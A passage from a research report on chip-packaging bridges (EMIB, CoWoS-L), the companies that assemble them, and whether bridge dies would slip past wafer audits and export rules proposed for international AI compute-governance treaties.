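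None of these statements mentions bridges. The explanation involving bridges comes from analysts, chiefly Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*. They argued that the dies, bridges, moulded interposer and substrate expanded by different amounts and warped the package, and they stressed that TSMC had to place the bridges between the two logic dies very accurately. They also reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the processor die's top metal layers and bumps.

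Other coverage adds little independent support. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* also blames CoWoS-L and warpage, but cites Patel and colleagues for the details. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* notes that Nvidia and TSMC had never confirmed the explanation. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* says the flaw was in the processor die.

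The two accounts may describe the same problem. The top metal layers and bumps belong to the processor die, so changing them would require a new GPU mask but would not change what the chip does. They are also the parts of the die closest to the package, where mechanical stress is likely to do damage. A weakness in the die could have gone unnoticed until TSMC joined it to the bridges and substrate. This explanation would fit everything Nvidia said, but neither company has published an analysis of the failed parts. The rumour that the bridges needed a redesign has less support, since Nvidia mentioned only the GPU mask.

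Slow shipments are also a poor measure of yield here. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC had too little CoWoS-L capacity anyway and was still converting lines from CoWoS-S. Nvidia's schedule was extremely ambitious too, at more than a million chips a quarter.

The yield loss and delay were fairly short-lived. According to Culpium, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell servers were due in early November 2024, slipped to January, and then moved up to early December. Epoch AI believes that the new mask had resolved the yield problem by late 2024 and that CoWoS-L continued to improve through 2025. Nvidia also had a fallback, the B200A. Patel and colleagues describe this planned version as having one logic die and four HBM stacks, and as able to use an ordinary silicon interposer.

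### What a newcomer should expect

A newcomer would begin well behind all of these companies. Intel has made EMIB in high volume since 2017, and its new version still yielded about 90 percent in trials. Unimicron is an established substrate maker, and its early yield goal was 50 percent. Nvidia and TSMC lost months to a flaw that, according to Capacity Media, TSMC discovered only late in the process. Public data is so scarce that any forecast is a guess, but a newcomer's first large packages would probably have an assembly yield below 50 percent. Reaching 80 or 90 percent might take a year or more of steady production.

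A sensible newcomer would avoid large packages. Suppose its success rate is 95 percent per bridge. A package with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks needs at least nine bridges, so its yield would be about 63 percent. A package with one logic die and four stacks, like the planned B200A, needs only four bridges, and its yield would be about 81 percent. For the same number of working logic dies, the smaller design would use about 23 percent less HBM. But each accelerator would be slower and would have to exchange more data through the circuit board or over cables.

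The programme could also choose shorter bridges, coarser bumps and plain EMIB without TSVs, and accept slower memory in return. Each of these choices makes alignment or soldering easier.

Engineers can do much of this practice without using up any HBM. They can learn to place bridges, control warpage and form solder joints with dummy dies that contain only simple test wiring or none at all. Hou and colleagues used dummy silicon in one of their samples to imitate a much larger package. Engineers could work this way for a programme's first year and start on real dies only when yield was tolerable. Some problems would still first appear with real dies, as may have happened with Nvidia's Blackwell.

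For a rough idea of the total loss, suppose a programme assembles its first 20,000 real packages at a yield of 30 percent, the next 40,000 at 60 percent, and the rest at 90 percent. It would need about 138,000 sets of dies to produce 100,000 working accelerators. The 38,000 failed packages would contain about 300,000 HBM stacks, enough for more than a third of another programme of the same size.

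## Who can assemble bridge packages today?

Intel and TSMC are the only companies that clearly assemble bridge packages in large numbers today. The Taiwanese contractors ASE and SPIL, which belong to the same group, probably made them for an AMD accelerator in 2021 and are preparing a new generation. Amkor, an American contractor, is setting up to assemble Intel's EMIB. Samsung offers a bridge package, but there is little sign that it makes one in volume. Inspectors could therefore still list most of the known capacity, though several more companies plan to start by the end of 2027.

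Who embeds the bridge depends on the design. For CoWoS-L, TSMC embeds the bridges and assembles the package. For EMIB, a substrate maker embeds the bridges in the board and Intel or a contractor later attaches the dies, so an inspector would have to watch both sets of factories.

| Company | Known sites or home country | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | New Mexico; Penang, Malaysia | EMIB in volume since 2017; first batches of EMIB-T | Products on sale for EMIB; Intel's own statements for EMIB-T |
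| TSMC | Taiwan | CoWoS-L in volume since 2024 | Products on sale and teardowns |
| ASE and SPIL | Taiwan | Probably made bridge packages for AMD in 2021; now qualifying a new generation | AMD's statements and published test packages |
| Powertech | Taiwan | Has qualified a version made on panels | AMD's and Powertech's statements |
| Amkor | Songdo, South Korea; later Arizona and Portugal | Preparing to assemble EMIB | Public agreement with Intel; press reports about Songdo |
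| Samsung | South Korea | Offers a bridge package | Its own marketing |
| IBM | Not specified | Plans a bridge package | One trade report |
| Ibiden, Shinko, Unimicron, AT&S | Japan, Taiwan, Austria | Substrate partners for EMIB | Press report of Intel's partner list |

### Intel's plants

Intel assembled all its EMIB packages in its own American and Malaysian plants until it began working with Amkor, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Taps Amkor’s Songdo Facility for EMIB Packaging* (2025). The American work is in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, where Intel has 2,700 employees and a packaging plant called Fab 9. The site also stacks dies by Intel's Foveros method, so the headcount is a poor guide to how many bridge packages it can make.

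The Malaysian site is growing faster. TrendForce's *Intel Eyes EMIB to Ramp up in 2H26* (2025) reports that the new $7 billion complex will handle both EMIB and Foveros. Kwon reports that construction of the packaging plant in Penang is 99 percent complete. A neighbouring assembly plant, PG18, started up in 2026 and will open officially in January 2027. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation in Penang over the two years from 2027, so many of the machines have probably not arrived yet.

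Intel has far more experience with bridges than any contractor, and some of that experience is with HBM, but it has never sold nearly as many AI accelerators as Nvidia.

### EMIB-T's first batches and customers

Intel has only just started producing EMIB-T. At a briefing on 4 December 2026, it said its first customer had finished a design and the first batches were in production, with larger volumes to follow in 2027. It also said it had given customers more than 20 test chips during the year and had validated HBM from all three memory makers for its 120-millimetre package. Intel did not name the customer, as GeekRadar points out, or say how many packages it had made. These statements are good evidence that a production line exists, but they give almost no indication of its capacity.

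The timing would fit MediaTek. According to Wccftech's *MediaTek Says Its Next-Gen Program Will Only Use Intel’s EMIB-T For Packaging*, MediaTek told a Goldman Sachs conference that it would hand over the finished design in the fourth quarter of 2026 and reach mass production by the fourth quarter of 2027. Neither company has confirmed that MediaTek is the first customer. Liu puts mass production of MediaTek's second data-centre chip in 2028, so either the schedule has slipped or the two reports concern different chips.

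Microsoft is the best-documented outside customer for EMIB. On 18 November 2026 it agreed to use the technology in chips it designs for Azure, its cloud service. The agreement also secures several years' supply of Intel's Xeon server processors, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure*. Shilov (2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*) calls Microsoft the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, although MediaTek had described its plans to investors in June.

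The Microsoft agreement is firm, but 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026) reports that the companies gave no contract value or quantity and did not specify which chips will use EMIB. Microsoft's Maia 100 and Maia 200 accelerators both used CoWoS-S. If a later Maia uses EMIB instead, a large buyer will have moved from silicon interposers to bridges.

Evidence for the other customers is weaker. 권 (2026), in *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화*, reports that Intel also named Amazon Web Services and Cisco at the December briefing, but as customers for its advanced packaging in general, so they may be using Foveros without any bridges. TrendForce reported in 2025 that Google planned to use EMIB in its 2027 AI processor and that Meta was considering it for its accelerators. TrendForce calls the Google chip TPU v9 and Kuo calls it TPU v8e, which suggests that both relied on supply-chain sources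 rather than a Google announcement.

### TSMC and its overflow

TSMC almost certainly has the technology to assemble bridge packages and can do so at scale. Its CoWoS-L packages hold Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia planned to make more than a million of those chips a quarter. No other company has shown that it can join HBM to logic dies over bridges in such numbers.

TSMC cannot meet all the demand, which is one reason other companies are learning to do the same work. Intel vice-president John Pitzer said in late 2025 that a CoWoS shortage had caused the first surge of interest in EMIB, although he thought customers had since come to want EMIB for its own merits. According to TrendForce, TSMC chairman C.C. Wei has welcomed competitors that add packaging capacity because TSMC can then sell more logic wafers.

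Some of this overflow may already be going to Intel. TrendForce cites a report in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* that TSMC's packaging orders for some customers it shares with Intel are moving to Intel's Malaysian plants. The report relies on unnamed sources, and analysts have tried to support it with figures for HBM shipments to Malaysia. Even if the report is right, the packages may not contain bridges.

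### AMD and the Taiwanese contractors

AMD is building a second supply line for bridge packages that relies on contractors. It built its MI200 packages with an elevated fanout bridge, a design much like SPIL's. The Frontier supercomputer alone contains nearly 38,000 of these packages, so whoever assembled them was producing far more than sample quantities. The contractors lost their most demanding known bridge product when AMD went back to silicon interposers.

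In May 2026, AMD announced investments of more than $10 billion in Taiwan, partly to bring back the bridge on a larger scale (AMD, 2026). It is working with ASE and SPIL to "develop and qualify" the next generation, which suggests this version was not yet in full production. The first announced product is Venice, a server processor. AMD has not said that its accelerators will use the same packaging.

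AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters that it was "still early in EFB development", referring to the elevated fanout bridge (Taipei Times, 2026). AMD and its partners are investing together so that capacity will be available from late 2026 to 2029. Su also said that AMD would keep buying CoWoS and divide its orders according to demand. The $10 billion covers AMD's whole Taiwanese supply chain, so it is a poor measure of how many bridge packages the contractors will be able to make.

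AMD's third contractor, Powertech Technology, may matter more to an inspector because it builds AMD's bridge layer on a rectangular panel, while ASE and SPIL build it as a wafer. AMD says that it and Powertech have qualified the panel version, which they call the industry's first. Qualification means that the package has passed its tests, usually before volume production begins. If Powertech succeeds, a moulded bridge package will no longer need a carrier wafer that an inspector could count.

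ASE is also working on bridges for accelerators. It introduced FOCoS-Bridge in 2023 and has since added TSVs to the bridges. In *ASE Rolls Out High-End Package For AI Apps*, LaPedus describes a test package 85 millimetres square that contains two identical modules. Each has a processor die, four HBM3 stacks, four bridges with TSVs and ten small passive components. The layout is close to a real accelerator's and shows that ASE can build one, but the package is a demonstration with no named customer.

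ASE could also enter the EMIB business. According to TrendForce, ASE's chief operating officer, Tien Wu, has said that the company can buy the substrates and then assemble and test packages for customers that choose EMIB-T. ASE would not have to embed any bridges, because the substrates would arrive with the bridges already inside.

### Amkor

Amkor is the first company to which Intel has outsourced EMIB assembly. The two announced a partnership in April 2025. *Amkor-Intel Partnership Expands EMIB Packaging Capacity* (Lizarraga, 2025) lists the locations as Amkor's plants in South Korea and Portugal and a new one in Arizona. By December 2025, Intel had reportedly set up its process at Amkor's K5 plant in Songdo, South Korea, which already packages chips for Nvidia and Apple. According to Converge Digest, production is planned to start in Korea in late 2026 and in Arizona later.

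It is unclear whether Amkor has met that date. *What Does Amkor Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports that two of its programmes for side-by-side dies, a class that includes both interposers and bridges, were still waiting to increase production in the fourth quarter of 2026. Amkor's third-quarter revenue was $1.99 billion, only 0.2 percent more than a year earlier. Neither fact is specific to EMIB, but together they make it unlikely that Amkor was already assembling large numbers of EMIB packages by September.

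Amkor's Arizona site is further off, with production planned to start in 2028, according to *Amkor working with AMD on advanced packaging* (Nellis, 2026). In September 2026 Amkor raised the planned investment to about $12 billion and the planned cleanroom area from 33,000 to 93,000 square metres. It attributed the expansion to customer commitments, but it will do many kinds of packaging and testing there and has not said how much of the campus is for EMIB.

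Amkor also has its own bridge technology, called S-Connect. LaPedus lists it among the industry's bridge packages but mentions no product that uses it.

### Samsung and IBM

Samsung has offered a bridge package for several years. In a presentation, Samsung (2023) described I-CubeE, which embeds silicon bridges in an interposer made of redistribution wiring. It gave I-CubeE's size as at least four reticles and claimed that, for a design with twelve HBM stacks, the package costs up to 22 percent less than one with a silicon interposer.

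Samsung now calls its bridge package Cube-E, but makes its strongest claims for the silicon-interposer version, which it describes as fully qualified and available for production at 3.3 reticles with up to eight HBM stacks. Samsung makes both HBM and advanced logic, so it could probably bring a bridge package into production faster than most newcomers if a customer wanted one. For that reason it belongs on an inspector's list, even though the evidence that it is producing bridge packages is weak.

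IBM is at an earlier stage. LaPedus reports that IBM plans to make packages with embedded bridges using a design from Deca, an American packaging-technology company, but gives no date or volume.

### The substrate makers

EMIB's bridges go into the board at a substrate factory, and few companies do this work. In April 2025 Intel named its main partners for EMIB substrates. TrendForce, citing the *Economic Daily News*, lists them as Ibiden and Shinko Electric from Japan, Unimicron from Taiwan and AT&S from Austria. Intel has shipped EMIB in volume for nine years, so at least one of its suppliers must have embedded bridges in very large numbers, but we can't tell which from the list.

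EMIB-T substrates are at an earlier stage. TrendForce reported in August 2026 that Unimicron had customer commitments and was working with two Japanese suppliers towards mass production in 2027. TrendForce did not name the suppliers, but Ibiden and Shinko are the obvious candidates. Unimicron was still trying to reach its first yield target, so its work looks more like qualification than steady production.

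Other companies embed components in substrates, though not necessarily bridges. DIGITIMES's *AI chip demand ignites embedded substrate race among Samsung, Ibiden, Unimicron* reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics moved early into embedded substrates and that Ibiden and Unimicron are preparing to follow. Ibiden and Unimicron were already Intel's partners for EMIB, so the article probably refers to another kind of embedding, perhaps of capacitors. Much of the skill would carry over to bridges, because both require placing a thin component precisely and burying it in a flat board.

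AMD's substrate suppliers are the Taiwanese companies Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus. They don't need to embed anything for AMD, whose bridges sit above the board, but they could still limit how fast bridge packages spread. Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck*, a short summary drafted with AI, cites earlier reporting that all three had sold out their high-end substrates, with orders running into 2028 and 2029. The summary is weak evidence for the exact dates, but it fits other reports that substrates are the main bottleneck for EMIB-T.

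### China

There is little public evidence that any Chinese company makes bridge packages in volume. The clearest sign of interest is a packaging company's draft document for a Hong Kong share listing. Its *Glossary of Technical Terms* includes a package called FOCT-L, short for "Fan-Out Connected Tech-Local Silicon Interconnect". The last three words are TSMC's name for its own bridges, so the package is presumably similar to CoWoS-L. The glossary lists FOCT-L among "ultra-high-end" technologies for next-generation products, but the entry is not evidence of a working line and gives no bridge size, yield or customer.

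A licence held by Tongfu Microelectronics, one of China's largest packaging companies, has attracted more attention. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, traces the licence to 2016. That year, AMD sold Tongfu an 85 percent stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million, and granted the plants a permanent, royalty-free licence to use its packaging technology for any customer. The American controls on advanced packaging that began in 2025 restrict shipments of chips, and Wilcox argues that they cannot undo a technology transfer made nine years earlier.

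The licence probably doesn't cover bridges. It applies to the technology AMD used in its packaging business at the time, and AMD's first bridge product came five years later. Wilcox describes the licensed methods as basic substrate-level processes that a company must master before moving on to advanced packages. The licence would therefore help Tongfu attach dies to an ordinary substrate, but not place a bridge to within a few micrometres or keep a moulded interposer flat.

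Tongfu is still a plausible newcomer. It told investors in March 2026 that it was "actively deploying" chiplet packaging, which joins several dies in one package and may or may not use bridges. In its 2016 filing, it named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, as an important customer. Wilcox found no public record of whether Tongfu has used AMD's technology for anyone else, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

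### How concentrated is the capacity?

For now, an inspector could cover nearly all known volume production by watching Intel, TSMC, the ASE group and Intel's substrate suppliers. If current plans hold, Amkor and Powertech will join them by the end of 2027, raising the number of groups that assemble bridge packages in volume from two or three to five. Samsung and IBM might bring the total to seven, which is still manageable and far smaller than the number of mature fabs that could make the bridges.

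Each company may use several sites, however, and the work is spreading to more countries. Intel did all its EMIB assembly in two countries until recently, and its agreement with Amkor adds South Korea and Portugal. Companies have strong incentives to keep expanding bridge assembly because CoWoS is scarce and bridges may be cheaper. TrendForce (2026) cites Wccftech for an estimate that EMIB-T costs about half as much as CoWoS. Even at the same price, Google, Microsoft and other large buyers would have reason to want a second supplier.

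Amkor's case shows roughly how quickly a contractor can learn bridge assembly from an experienced company. About eight months passed between its agreement with Intel and the report that the process was in place at Songdo, and the plan allowed about another year before production. Amkor had an experienced partner and a modern plant, so 18 to 20 months is probably close to the minimum for a contractor starting from a similar position. A company that had to build the plant first, or learn without Intel's help, would take longer.

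Commercial expansion on this timescale is easy to follow because companies announce their plans to attract customers and investors. But a list based on public statements would miss a production line that a state wanted to hide. This is a particular problem in China, where neither a glossary entry nor a licence for older technology is enough to tell whether anyone is already embedding bridges. Inspectors would need declarations from the packaging companies and substrate makers there, and the right to visit their plants.

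Substrate makers are especially worth watching because one company can embed the bridges and another can attach the dies. If substrate makers sell boards with the bridges already inside, as ASE's plans assume, a buyer only needs to attach the dies, which many more companies can do. An EMIB programme that bought its boards would still need one of the few suppliers able to embed bridges. A programme that copied CoWoS-L could avoid those suppliers by embedding the bridges in its own moulded layer and mounting the result on an ordinary substrate.

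## Would bridge dies escape an audit of interposer wafer starts?

Bridge dies would escape an audit that counts only silicon interposers. A state could build a million accelerators a year with EMIB or CoWoS-L, and the auditor would find no interposer wafers. A wider audit that included moulded interposers would find CoWoS-L but not EMIB. To find both, inspectors would have to check what mature fabs make, and they would probably need to examine the wafers themselves, because a fab could conceal a small programme within its ordinary losses. However, none of the main treaty proposals relies on counting interposers, so bridges leave the published plans mostly intact.

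### What the proposals would count

Scher and colleagues have drafted the fullest treaty text. Under Article VI, an international body would coordinate the monitoring of HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow every new AI chip until it reached a declared data centre. The article does not mention interposers or bridges. It leaves the definition of "relevant hardware" and the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. They could include an interposer count in that annex. They could also list bridges, but because the article covers facilities "potentially producing" relevant hardware, this might extend monitoring to most of the world's mature fabs.

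*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes starting the count at fabs that can make chips at 14 nanometres or below, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Each wafer's chain of custody would begin there and continue through packaging, which the paper describes as less concentrated. A bridge made in a 65-nanometre fab would enter the package from outside that chain.

An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* considers a fab that declares its machines honestly but under-reports its output. It suggests putting instruments on the machines, checking the fab's purchases and inspecting whatever leaves the site. These measures would suit an audit of bridge dies quite well, but the appendix applies them only to cutting-edge fabs.

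*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the closest thing to a wafer audit. Chipmakers would log each batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger, and regulators would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. The paper also proposes registering critical equipment, including machines for packages like CoWoS. But the ledger is meant for makers of high-performance AI chips, so it would not cover a fab that makes only passive bridges.

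Inspectors could also look at materials. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the inputs that governments might restrict, and suggests inspecting fabs to check that they make only a permitted number of chips or only authorised designs. Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits in fab inspections, which they think could be ready in less than a year. They are less sure about tracking raw materials, because the materials may not be specific enough to AI. Blank wafers, for example, are used to make every kind of chip.

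None of these works specifies an audit of interposer wafers, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't list one among the policies in the eight proposals they compare. The idea is still worth testing because someone drafting a technical annex might well look for a part that is large, necessary and easy to count.

### Bridges under American export rules

The United States regulates several parts of an accelerator, but its main rules barely cover passive bridges. The most relevant is the foundry due diligence rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A few months earlier, TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend processors. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had ordered the wafers as if for its own products.

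Under the rule, fabs and packaging contractors must presume that a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer has approved or authorised status, if an approved contractor packages the chip, or if the fab packages it outside China and certain other countries and attests to its transistor count. The law firm ArentFox Schiff gives the limit as 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

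A passive bridge does not trigger the presumption, because it has no transistors and comes from an older process. It also hardly affects the package's total transistor count. Suppose a regulator credited each bridge with as many transistors as a 65-nanometre process could fit in its area, roughly 2 million per square millimetre. Twelve long bridges, with a combined area of 648 square millimetres, would add about 1.3 billion, or 4 percent of the basic limit. An active bridge made at 28 nanometres would also fall outside the node test.

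But the finished Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors and plenty of HBM, so no choice of bridge would get it under the limit. The rule also gives officials some information about who orders advanced logic. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, an authorised designer must give the fab information, including a form about end users, and the fab passes this information to the government. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status lasts 180 days. Nobody has to file an end-user form for a passive bridge.

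A second rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists as effective 2 December 2024, added controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the Bureau says that every HBM stack now in production exceeds the control threshold.

The equipment controls could slow a fab that had to import tools for making TSVs or for advanced packaging, depending on each tool's specifications. They would not stop a fab that already owned the tools, or one making plain bridges, which need no TSVs. An export licence covers only the shipment of a machine, so it gives an inspector no information about what the fab did with the machine afterwards.

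### Counting silicon interposers

An auditor could draw the boundary of a count in at least three places. The table shows how many wafers a month there would be to count under each design if a programme built a million packages a year of the size in the worked example, assuming every part works.

| What the auditor counts | Programme uses CoWoS-S | Programme uses CoWoS-L | Programme uses EMIB or EMIB-T |
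|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer wafers | 4,200 to 5,600 | 0 | 0 |
| All wafer-format interposers | 4,200 to 5,600 | 4,200 to 5,600 | 0 |
| Everything mature fabs make | 4,200 to 5,600 | 820 to 950 | 820 to 950 |

An audit of interposer wafer starts would miss bridge dies completely. A violator would have to redesign its package and the bumps on its dies to use bridges, but Nvidia made that change from one chip generation to the next for purely commercial reasons.

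This audit could also mislead inspectors about lawful production. When Nvidia moved to Blackwell, it planned to convert its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. During such a conversion, an auditor who counted only silicon interposers would see their number fall while the number of accelerators rose, and might conclude that the industry was slowing down.

The count would still cover accelerators that use silicon interposers, such as AMD's MI300 and Microsoft's Maia 200. That would help check declarations from companies with no reason to cheat, but a state that wanted to hide its production could choose another package.

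### Counting every wafer-format interposer

A better definition would include the moulded interposers in CoWoS-L and in similar packages from ASE and SPIL. A million packages a year would again put thousands of wafers a month through a packaging line. Few companies run such lines, and inspectors could probably watch all the known ones.

Wafer starts would be the wrong unit, however. A silicon interposer uses up the wafer it starts on, but a moulded interposer only sits on a carrier wafer, which the factory later removes. Factories can often clean and reuse these carriers. If each carrier lasted ten trips, a line making 4,200 interposer wafers a month would need only 420 new carriers a month. Inspectors would have to count trips through the moulding equipment, or finished interposers, instead of deliveries of blank wafers.

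They would also need a minimum size, because factories package huge numbers of phone processors using similar moulded layers. The minimum should be fairly easy to set, since one reticle-sized logic die and four HBM stacks together cover about 1,300 square millimetres, several times the area of a typical phone processor. A minimum of 1,000 square millimetres would separate the two.

EMIB is the bigger gap. Powertech's panel-based version of AMD's bridge package would also escape the audit, but changing "wafer" to "wafer or panel" would cover it. To cover EMIB, inspectors would also have to count package substrates with bridges inside them, which means auditing a different industry.

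### Declaring everything a mature fab makes

The third audit would follow the bridges to where they begin. Mature fabs would declare all their products, and inspectors would apply the bookkeeping of a wafer-start audit to each one. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium and plutonium. They calculate what they call material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

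In a nuclear plant, the amount of material that appears to be missing is rarely zero, even when nobody has stolen anything, because no instrument measures liquids and powders perfectly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms a year, and if its measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and inspections.

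Wafers should be much easier to account for because they are separate objects and usually have identification marks. If a fab received 44,000 wafers and shipped 43,000, inspectors could ask to see the other thousand. But wafers can fail to become products for many legitimate reasons. Machines break some and contaminate others. Engineers also run test wafers to check the equipment, and may polish them and use them again.

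Fabs rarely publish how much they scrap, so suppose that one with 44,000 wafer starts a month loses 2 percent, or 880 wafers. A manager could then record all 820 bridge wafers for the million-package programme as scrap. A very well-run fab might lose only half a percent, but those 220 wafers would still cover the 82 that the 100,000-package programme needs.

If the false records are complete, the material unaccounted for is exactly zero. The auditor could only notice that the fab seemed to scrap more wafers than it should. Suppose the auditor can estimate the fab's true losses with a standard error of 0.5 percent of its wafers, or 220 a month, and raises an alarm when the reported losses exceed the estimate by 1.65 standard errors, about 360 wafers. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest fab would set off a false alarm one month in twenty. The chances of catching a dishonest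 one would be:

| Programme | Bridge wafers hidden per month | Chance of an alarm in that month |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 packages a year, long bridges | 82 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 packages a year, 5 by 5 mm bridges | 370 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 packages a year, mixed sizes | 590 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 packages a year, long bridges | 820 | 98% |

The audit works quite well against a programme that makes a million packages a year in one fab, but it has little chance of detecting one that makes 100,000. The larger programme could also divide its wafers among ten fabs, so that each supplied only 100,000 packages a year, as in the first row.

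Waiting longer helps only if the auditor's errors are random. Random errors partly cancel out over twelve months, which raises the chance of catching the smallest programme from about 10 percent to about 36 percent. But if the auditor overestimates the losses of a particular kind of machine every month, the chance stays at about 10 percent however long the audit runs.

Inspectors could require the fab to keep its scrapped wafers until someone had counted them. A month's 820 scrapped wafers weigh about 105 kilograms, so they would be easy to store. The fab could smash cheap blank wafers and present the pieces as scrap, so inspectors would have to check identification marks and look for the layers described in the records. Keeping and checking the wafers would make false scrap reports much riskier, at modest cost.

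Monitoring what leaves the factory would be less useful. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle leaving a former production site that was large enough to carry a relevant missile. But a bridge measuring 3 by 18 millimetres and 75 micrometres thick weighs only about 9 milligrams. A year's supply for 100,000 accelerators weighs about 11 kilograms and could be carried out in a few suitcases.

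### Sampling wafers instead of balancing the books

Inspectors could also pick wafers at random and look at them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives a formula for the number of AI chips that inspectors should sample, and it works equally well for wafers:

number to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the chance of detection that the inspectors want, M is the number of hidden items and N is the total number of items they choose from. They would need to examine about 120 wafers out of 44,000 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of 820 bridge wafers. If there were only 82 bridge wafers, they would need to examine about 1,230.

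Inspectors can spread these samples over a year if the programme runs all year, because bridges' share of the fab's output stays the same. Sampling about 100 wafers a month would then give a 90 percent chance of detecting even the smaller programme within the year. Since the 82 wafers would fill only four carriers, inspectors should take each sample from a different carrier.

This is far better than the material balance, and it may be affordable. If the world's mature capacity is five million wafers a month, it equals about 114 fabs of this size, and sampling 1,230 wafers a year at each would mean examining about 140,000 wafers a year. By coincidence, that is also the same paper's estimate of how many items IAEA inspectors examine each year in their inventory checks. The real number of fabs is larger because many are smaller, but inspectors could concentrate on states they had some reason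 to worry about and on fabs with copper wiring.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from every wafer in the building. A fab could keep its bridge wafers in an undeclared room, or run them on nights when no inspector is there. The nuclear paper recommends checking floor plans for hidden rooms, and short-notice visits would help detect the night runs. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognize a bridge die.

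### Telling a bridge from other passive silicon

A fab could hide bridge dies by declaring their wafers as silicon capacitors or radio filters, and every wafer total would still be correct. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives hidden manufacturing capability as the way around chip-factory inspections, but here inspectors could see the fab and all its machines, and only the purpose of one product would be secret.

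The distinctive features of a finished bridge are dense groups of contacts near opposite edges and hundreds of nearly parallel copper wires between them. Many bridges are also long and narrow. A silicon capacitor doesn't need so many wires from one side to the other, and a radio filter usually has a few large coils and plates. A small silicon interposer is the hardest to distinguish from a bridge, because it does the same job and differs mainly in size.

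Bridges for memory are even easier to identify. JEDEC's standards fix the layout of the contacts on an HBM stack, so a bridge that connects to standard HBM needs a matching pattern at one end. An inspector with a microscope and a copy of that pattern could recognise the bridge without knowing anything about the processor. A state that made its own memory or had custom base dies could change the layout, but a programme that relied on diverted commercial HBM would have to keep it. Bridges between two logic dies have no common pattern, so they would be easier to disguise.

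A wafer halfway through production shows inspectors less than a finished one. They could identify bridge dies more clearly from the mask design files, but a mature fab may make hundreds of products for customers who do not want outsiders to see their designs. More companies might accept software that compares the files with known bridge patterns and reports only the matches.

Employees are another source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's mask, because it involves software approvals, physical tests and several layers of sign-off. A new bridge would leave at least as many records. But most of the employees involved would see only an order for a simple passive part. They could answer an inspector's questions about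 its design without knowing it was for an accelerator, so a general appeal for whistleblowers might produce nothing.

### Lawful bridges as cover

Even a correctly identified bridge may be legal. Intel has put bridges in server processors and reprogrammable chips for years, and AMD plans to use them in its Venice server processor. Suppose a company made five million server processors a year, each with ten bridges of 5 by 5 millimetres. At about 2,700 bridges per wafer, it would need roughly 1,540 wafers a month, nearly twice as many as the million-accelerator programme with long bridges. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that ordinary computing could easily use more bridges than a secret AI programme.

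The problem would remain under a complete ban on new AI chips, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible. Fabs could still make non-AI chips, so they could still make the bridges for server processors.

An auditor would have to match each bridge design to a declared package and then compare quantities. If a company made ten million bridges for a processor that uses ten, it should have about a million processors. This is harder with TSMC's bridges because TSMC lets customers use the same LSI bridge design in several products. Outsiders also do not know how many bridges a factory ruins, which makes the quantities harder to compare.

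A lawful programme that makes a million accelerators a year with twelve bridges each could tell inspectors that half of its substrates fail, and so order 24 million bridges. The claim would sound reasonable, because Unimicron's early yield target for EMIB substrates was about 50 percent. If the true yield were 90 percent, the programme would need only 13.3 million bridges. The remaining 10.7 million would be enough for about 800,000 more good packages at the same yield, before any losses in later assembly. To prevent this, inspectors would have to see the failed substrates too.

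A state that made a false yield claim of this kind would have most of the bridges it needed for a second programme nearly as large as the first, without running any undeclared wafers.

### Does CoWoS really have no alternative?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments can control the supply of new chips, partly because TSMC dominates packaging. They write that CoWoS has "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". If that is right, an inspector might feel safe concentrating on TSMC.

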